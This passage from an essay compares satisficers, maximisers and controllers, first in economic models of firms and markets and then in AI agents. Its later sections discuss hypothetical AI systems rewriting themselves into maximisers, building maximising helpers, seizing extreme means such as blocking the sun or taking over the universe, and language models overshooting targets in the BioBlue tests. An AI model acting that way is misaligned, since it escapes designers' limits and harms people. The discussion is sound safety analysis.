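Competition can also push firms to improve even if they are all satisficers. In Cyert and March's account, discussed earlier, a firm may start looking for changes when its results fall below its aspiration level. If it finds a change that takes customers from a rival, the rival's results fall, and the rival may start looking too. *The Red Queen in organizational evolution* (Barnett and Hansen, 1996) describes this loop. The name "Red Queen" comes from evolutionary theory and refers to the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is.

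Suppose two banks share 100 customers in proportion to the quality of their service, and each is satisfied with 50. Whenever a bank has fewer, it looks for an improvement and adopts the first that gets it to 50 or more. Improvements come in steps of 4 points.

| Step | Quality at A | Quality at B | Customers of A | Customers of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | 44 | 56 |
| A improves | 12 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
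| B improves | 12 | 14 | 46 | 54 |
| A improves | 16 | 14 | 53 | 47 |
| B improves | 16 | 18 | 47 | 53 |

Bank A has doubled the quality of its service and gained only three customers. Neither bank has compared all the available improvements and, unlike the two rivals in the previous section, neither wants to be ahead. They keep improving their service because each improvement is a little more than the bank making it needed. If A had found an improvement worth exactly 2 points, both banks would have had 50 customers and stopped. They would also stop if a bank got used to having 46 customers and lowered its aspiration level.

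Barnett and Hansen tested their account on the failure rates of retail banks in Illinois, thousands of which operated during the twentieth century. They predicted that what a bank had learned from recent competition would help it survive, but that lessons from the distant past would make it more likely to fail, because a bank can become very good at something that no longer works. They also expected more failures among banks that had to adapt to many different generations of rivals. The failure rates supported these predictions.

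The harm from old lessons is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition had made the banks maximisers, since a maximiser would drop a method once a better one was available. The harm is easier to explain if banks keep a method as long as it works well enough. However, the failure rates do not show how bank managers searched, and a bank that has just survived strong competition may have been a better bank to begin with.

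### Whether the market removes everyone else

Economists who think that competition removes non-maximisers usually cite Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953). *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner 1999) quotes Friedman's argument that a business will prosper and grow if it happens to behave as a well-informed maximiser would, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. For Friedman, it doesn't matter whether the owner calculates or follows habit. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised expected returns, which is maximising only in the weak sense.

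Alchian was more cautious. He thought that the firms that survive are those that make a profit, and that a firm only needs to do better than its rivals. If three bakeries can make a loaf for $3, $3.50 and $4, competition may close the two with higher costs. The remaining bakery has the lowest costs of the three, but nobody has found out whether a loaf could be made for $2.

Sidney Winter objected that selection acts on what firms do in the conditions they meet, rather than on the rules that lead them to do it. Suppose the market has ruined every house dealer except those who hold out for the best reservation value. If offers then become more expensive to obtain, the best value falls, but a dealer who holds out for the old one out of habit will keep doing so, because she has no way to work out the new one.

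Winter also pointed out that selection works only if profitable firms expand. If the owner of the best bakery in town is content with one shop, the other bakeries can stay in business. He and Richard Nelson showed that profit maximisers come to dominate, because their retained earnings grow fastest, in a model that makes the strong assumptions that prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology.

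When firms are large enough to affect prices, a maximiser can do worse than a rival that does not maximise. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can gain an advantage through "spiteful" behaviour, which reduces its own profit but reduces its competitors' profits more. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3. That firm then earns 15 and its rival earns 12, so a market that removes the less profitable firm will remove the one that had been maximising.

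The maximiser can respond by cutting its output to 3.5, but then it earns 12.25 and the other firm earns 17.5, which is more than the 16 that each earned at first. An owner who wants as much profit as possible may therefore earn more by hiring a manager who wants something else, such as a large market share. Armstrong's *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* discusses this possibility, including the benefits of overconfident managers.

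### How a profit maximiser goes bankrupt

Dutta and Radner reached a more surprising result with a model that doesn't involve spite. A firm has a reserve of capital that rises and falls with its partly random earnings. The owner decides how much to pay out to herself and her investors, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. Profit is the expected total of these payments, with later ones counting for less.

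A dollar left in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but nobody receives it now. Each extra dollar also gives less protection than the one before. Once the reserve reaches a certain level, another dollar is worth more paid out than kept. A profit maximiser pays out nothing below this level and everything above it, so the reserve never grows past that level.

From that level, a long enough run of losses can always empty the reserve. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this happening before the reserve next returns to the top. The firm then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 such episodes and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Over an unlimited time, it is practically certain to fail.

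A less greedy owner can avoid this. If the firm's mean earnings are m a year with variance s, it starts with a reserve of y, and it pays out a constant w that is less than m, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

With m = 2, s = 10, y = 10 and w = 1, this is about 86%. It falls to 63% if the owner pays out 1.5 a year, and to zero if she pays out 2 or more. The cautious firm survives because its reserve has no upper limit and tends to grow, so eventually only a very large run of losses could empty it.

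She also has to persuade investors to finance her. In the model they care only about expected returns. Firms differ in how much they could earn, and only a firm that can barely offer the market return has to maximise profit to attract investors. Suppose the market requires a firm to return $1.20 in present value for each dollar invested, and her firm could return $1.50. It can give its investors 80% of what a maximiser would have paid out, which is exactly the market return, and keep the other 20% as extra protection.

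Several assumptions drive the result:

- Every available course of action is risky.
- Returns on extra capital diminish, so there is a point at which it pays to stop accumulating it.
- A firm that runs out of money closes. If it could always raise more at a bearable cost, the maximiser would keep going.
- The most productive firms are scarce, or else firms have no start-up costs that they cannot recover.

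If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, investors would finance only profit maximisers, and Friedman's argument would hold. The argument fails even if copying is only delayed. Dutta and Radner did not include takeovers, which could matter a good deal because a firm with very large cash reserves is an attractive target.

They also showed that profit maximisers become a negligible share of firms even if new ones keep arriving, but this can take a very long time. Suppose ten new maximisers start up every year and last 30 years on average, so that about 300 exist at any time. If one other new firm a year is immortal, the immortal firms take 300 years to match the maximisers in number and 2,700 years to outnumber them nine to one. Few markets last that long. The result is also about the number of firms, not their sales.

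Dutta and Radner's model also does not show that satisficers win. It undermines the inference from "this firm has survived" to "this firm maximises profit", but the survivors may still maximise something else. An owner might, for example, choose every action to make survival as likely as possible. Dutta and Radner deliberately left open what the survivors want.

### Traders who bid at random

A market might work as if its members maximised even if they do not. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that made random bids and offers. A trade took place when a bid met an offer. The programs learned nothing and had no aim. The only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than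 it had cost. With this restriction, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

A market with one seller and two buyers shows why. The seller has one chair that cost her $4. Anna values it at $10 and Ben at $6, so the gain from trade is $6 if Anna gets it and $2 if Ben does. In each round, a randomly chosen buyer and the seller each name a random price: Anna between $0 and $10, Ben between $0 and $6, and the seller between $4 and $10. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the offer, and otherwise a new round starts. Anna can meet many more of the seller's offers than Ben can, so she gets the chair 84% of the time. The average gain is about $5.40, or 90% of the maximum.

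If Anna and Ben could both bid anything from 0 to 10, each would get the chair half the time and the average gain would be $4, or 67% of the maximum. So much of the gain that we might have credited to clever bidding comes from the budget limits.

This is the clearest case of results that look maximised without maximisers, but the traders are not entirely mindless. Gode and Sunder treated the budget limit as a discipline that the market imposes. In an ordinary shop, though, nothing stops Ben from paying $9 for a chair that is worth $6 to him. To avoid that, he has to know what the chair is worth to him and refuse a bad bargain, which takes a little rational choice. In Simon's terms, each trader has an aspiration level of making no loss.

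*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the results and found that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading protocol. High efficiency also does not show that the price is the one maximising traders would have reached, and critics have disputed whether prices in these simulations settle there. Anna's purchase of the chair produces a gain of $6 whether she pays $4.50 or $9.50, because the price only affects how she and the seller divide that gain.

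### Firms that want to be average

Competition for investors can also make firms compete less for customers. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many separate markets, each with two firms. In the long run, every firm has to earn at least the average profit in the economy or risk bankruptcy, a takeover or the replacement of its managers. A firm that earns at least the average carries on as before, while one that earns less tries something else, possibly at random. These firms are satisficers whose aspiration level is the average profit.

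Suppose that in each round two firms earn 2 each if both keep prices high and 1 each if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more in that round by cutting, so a maximiser that considered only the current round would always cut.

In Dixon's economy, almost every pair of firms ends up keeping prices high. As long as some pairs already do, the average profit is more than 1. Two firms that have both cut their prices are therefore below average and try something else. If only one has cut its price, the other earns nothing and tries something else. Two firms that both charge high prices earn 2, which is never below average here, so a pair that reaches this state stays in it.

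If firms earning below the average choose between high and low prices by tossing a coin, and a quarter of pairs keep prices high at the start, about 76% of pairs do so after ten rounds and about 92% after twenty. As more pairs keep prices high, the average rises towards 2, and the remaining firms have to earn that much too.

Dixon's theorem does not apply to every market. If a firm that cut its price alone earned 6 instead of 3, the two firms would average 3 each, more than each earns when both keep prices high, and high prices might not last. The result also fails if dissatisfied firms always choose the best reply to their rival, because the best reply is to cut prices. It holds again if those firms have even a small chance of trying the other option.

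Neither firm in a pair has worked out anything, and each could immediately earn a larger profit by cutting its price. Someone who saw only their prices might still think the two firms had worked out how to maximise their joint profit and agreed to do it.

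## What the distinction predicts about artificial agents

If we see only the prices in Dixon's economy, we have to guess the rule behind them. With an artificial system the problem is often the reverse, because we may know the rule and want to predict the behaviour. Vaniver was discussing this problem when he claimed that controllers are a third class of agent. He wrote that if we know only that a system is an intelligent optimiser, we should expect outcomes that it ranks highly. If we also know its actuators, the parts through which it affects the world, we should expect outcomes that use them.

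### The street that is too bright

His example was a street-lighting system that might destroy the sun or buy umbrellas to reduce the brightness. Suppose the reference value is 20 units of brightness and the gain is 0.5. On a bright evening the street has 30 units, so a proportional controller tries to remove 5. At noon the street has 1,000 units, and the same controller tries to remove 490. This response is still proportional to the error, but no longer mild. If the controller can only dim its lamps, it switches them off and can do nothing more. The sun is then safe because the controller cannot affect it, whatever its gain.

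Buying umbrellas would not prove that the system is a controller either, because a minimal-effort satisficer would probably buy them too, and so would a maximiser that takes into account the resources its actions use. A maximiser whose goal is to get the brightness as close to 20 as possible, whatever resources that takes, might instead block out the sun and use lamps, which it can adjust exactly.

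Vaniver qualified his own prediction. A controller outputs only an amount of effort, and something has to turn that amount into an action. If the controller is wired to a dimmer switch, the action is easy to predict. But it might instead be connected to a search program that picks whichever method is most likely to remove exactly 5 units. Umbrellas might work 95% of the time, because the wind can blow them over, while a giant screen in orbit might work 99% of the time. The program would then pick the screen, even though the controller called for only a small reduction.

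Vaniver thought that a superhuman intelligence would probably rely heavily on numerical optimisation, and that such methods often find solutions their designers did not expect. He wrote that once an optimiser chooses how to reduce the error, we should go back to cautious assumptions about what the system can do. He added that an actuator can be less simple than it looks. For example, a cable that carries plain text is a powerful actuator if people read the text and act on it.

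### A satisficer that can rewrite itself

Satisficers have a similar problem. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can rewrite its own program. (His complaint that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined came four years later.) His satisficer values paperclips and is content with an expected total of 9, which it has if it is 90% sure of having made ten. The argument runs:

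1. A satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to its threshold.
2. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because it always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
3. If a satisficer has a plan that reaches the threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which can carry out the plan.
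4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting the program is simple, rewriting is the easier way.

Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to forbid every version of this move.

He allowed an exception to the claim that a maximiser always does at least as well, when others penalise an agent for being a maximiser. One commenter thought that a satisficer might prefer to make modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.

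Another commenter asked what the threshold applies to. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that sees no value in a tenth paperclip would consider the gamble practically worthless, so it would have good reason not to become an unlimited maximiser, which might take such gambles. But this agent already maximises a capped utility function, and Armstrong thought it might obsessively count its paperclips.

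The last premise establishes less than the word "want" in Armstrong's title suggests, because a satisficer in general has no preference for the easier way. One commenter pointed out that a satisficer that takes the first good enough action it finds will rewrite itself only if it considers rewriting before it finds another one. Others asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its threshold would change. Armstrong answered that it might not expect to reach the threshold without changing.

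A commenter called BruceyB described such a case. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, because they would satisfy her, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore raise her expected total to her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the game starts.

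But a much smaller change would also work, since Sally only has to commit to refusing the 9. An agent that chose a complete strategy in advance would not have to rewrite anything. Armstrong concluded from this that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway. One commenter replied that it would still differ from a maximiser whenever several strategies passed the threshold, because it could choose among them as before.

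A satisficer could also build a maximising helper instead of becoming a maximiser itself, and the helper might keep maximising after the satisficer had reached its threshold. Designers would therefore have to do more than prevent an agent from changing its own program.

### Whether the argument applies to a controller

Armstrong's argument does not apply to a bare proportional controller, which does not compare actions or calculate expected utilities and so never evaluates whether to rewrite its program.

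A reference value also differs from a satisficer's threshold because it sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. Armstrong's follow-up, *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), explains that a satisficer accepts anything a maximiser would do because it has only a lower limit. An agent that has to keep its expected utility within a range may reject the maximiser's choice because its expected utility is too high.

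Suppose an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and wants an average between 4 and 6. Before it chooses, one of the three becomes unavailable at random. A maximiser would get 10 two-thirds of the time and 5 otherwise, so its average of 8.3 would be too high. The agent can instead take the 5 whenever it is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, which averages 5.

Armstrong acknowledged that giving an agent a target range does not make it safe. The agent could follow the maximiser's most extreme plan nine times out of ten and deliberately waste the tenth opportunity. In the 2011 discussion, a reader had suggested penalising every paperclip above the ninth. Someone replied that the agent might then take over the universe to make sure there were exactly nine.

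The same could happen with the street lights if the controller contained a planner. If the planner accepted any plan that kept the expected error below 1 unit, it would be a satisficer about error, and it could accept a plan to hand the street over to a machine that minimises error regardless of the consequences. The 2015 commenter's description of a controller as a satisficer is harmless when applied to a thermostat, but Armstrong's argument applies to a system that fits the description and can plan.

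### Selection and control

Abram Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* helps explain why a planner makes such a difference. His main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries candidate solutions one after another, evaluates each, and outputs one. Its failed attempts use only computing time. A guided missile, his example of control, gets only one flight, and each turn it makes affects what it can do next.

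Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which restricts the word "optimizer" to systems that search internally for options that score well on an objective they represent. By this definition a bottle cap is not an optimiser, although it keeps water in the bottle. The paper notes that one could still say the cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this is maximising only in the weak sense. Demski worried that the definition also excludes much more powerful things such as plants, which he compared to very complex thermostats.

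Demski's distinction between selection and control only partly matches the one between maximisers, satisficers and controllers. His mainly concerns whether an agent can try options without committing itself, while the other concerns how the agent decides what to do. A bare proportional controller does control without selection. A chess program that looks for the best move does both, because it searches through many possible moves but cannot take back the one it plays. Simon's house seller also does both, because she filters offers but cannot go back to a buyer she has refused.

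Demski was not sure how to distinguish selection from control. He thought the best version of the distinction was that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this well, since organisms live and die throughout the process. He also considered that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, and that a chess program needs both.

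Demski's most useful observation for the street lights is that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. This makes Vaniver's caveat more serious, because the systems that could do the most damage are then the least likely to be bare controllers. Demski thinks a controller without a search could still be dangerous if it pushed effectively towards the wrong thing, but it would not pretend to be harmless as part of a plan.

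### Agents that aim for an average

Designers can give a planning agent a goal other than maximising a quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a method that Dima, Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed. The agent gets a set of acceptable values, called an aspiration, for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, the aspiration might contain every way of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. Unlike Simon's aspiration level, an aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

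The simplest case has one quantity and one target value. SatisfIA, a research project on such agents, illustrates it with an agent shopping for apples. The agent can stay at home or go to the market. Walking always gets it there, while public transport gets it there two times out of three and otherwise leaves it with no apples. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6.

The agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each position. These are 3 and 6 apples at the market, and therefore also if it walks, but 2 and 4 if it takes public transport. Suppose it has to get 3 apples on average and takes public transport. Since 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, it aims for the halfway point of the range wherever it ends up. If it reaches the market, it aims for 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and tosses a coin to choose between one pack and two. If it doesn't get there, it has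 nothing left to decide. Its average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as required.

When no single action meets the target, the agent randomises between one that would give too much and one that would give too little. With several quantities, the possible totals form a region instead of an interval. The agent then shifts its set of acceptable totals to fit its new position and shrinks the set if necessary. Dima and colleagues prove that this fulfils the original aspiration if it is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. They assume a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

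The method solves Sally's problem without turning her into a maximiser. Her expected total before the toss can be anything from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the interval. After the toss she aims for the top of the new interval, so if she wins she aims for 10 and refuses the 9.

However, an agent can get the average right without holding the quantity at a reference value. The shopper on public transport ends up with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time. Once it is at the market, it may buy 6 to make up for journeys that might have failed but didn't. A proportional controller with a reference value of 3 and a gain of 1 would buy 3. In a more alarming example from SatisfIA, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect so that the average temperature is right.

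The algorithm is designed to avoid this by choosing less extreme actions. There are usually many ways to reach a target, so designers can add further criteria, such as low variability. In the apple example, that would favour walking to the market and buying exactly 3. But the agent needs a full model of its environment and has to work out the maximiser's policy to know the upper limits, so it has none of the bare controller's simplicity.

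### Language models and set points

SatisfIA assumes that designers will write the decision rule rather than let it emerge from training, so it excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network. Language models are such networks, so we have to test whether they can keep a quantity steady.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten runs of 100 steps for each task. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target by deciding at each step how many units to consume. Consumption raised the level, random changes moved it up or down, and small deviations carried no penalty. The model could not lower the level itself, so when the level was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait.

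Both models mostly succeeded when they had to control one quantity, but with two independent quantities they sometimes pushed one far above its target. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption of one resource by 5 units at a time until it was consuming 325 units in a step. The level finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent replies or reverting to a tendency to maximise, but did not test either explanation. The steady increases of 5 look more like a continued pattern than a response to the error.

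The models were not successfully maximising their reward, although the paper compares such failures to runaway optimisers. In another task, they could allocate up to 10 units per step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one good from the 11th step and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If the value of each good were the square root of its amount, this would be worth about 45, compared with about 50 for an equal split. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

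Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by hand and did not report how often they occurred. They also prompted the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged the models to increase quantities. Results from two small models tested in early 2025 are weak evidence about newer models.

Even so, the step-by-step records are informative. These are some of GPT-4o mini's choices in another run with two quantities, A and B:

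| Step | A before the choice | B before the choice | Units of A consumed | Units of B consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 below target | 6 below target | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 below | 2 below | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 below | 4 above | 4 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 below | 115 above | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 below | 121 above | 4 | 5 |

In the early steps, the model acted exactly like a proportional controller with a gain of 1 that could not remove anything. At the end it still treated A this way, but it was adding to B when B was more than 100 units too high. Someone who saw only the first few steps could reasonably have called the model a controller, but would have been badly wrong about how it later treated B.
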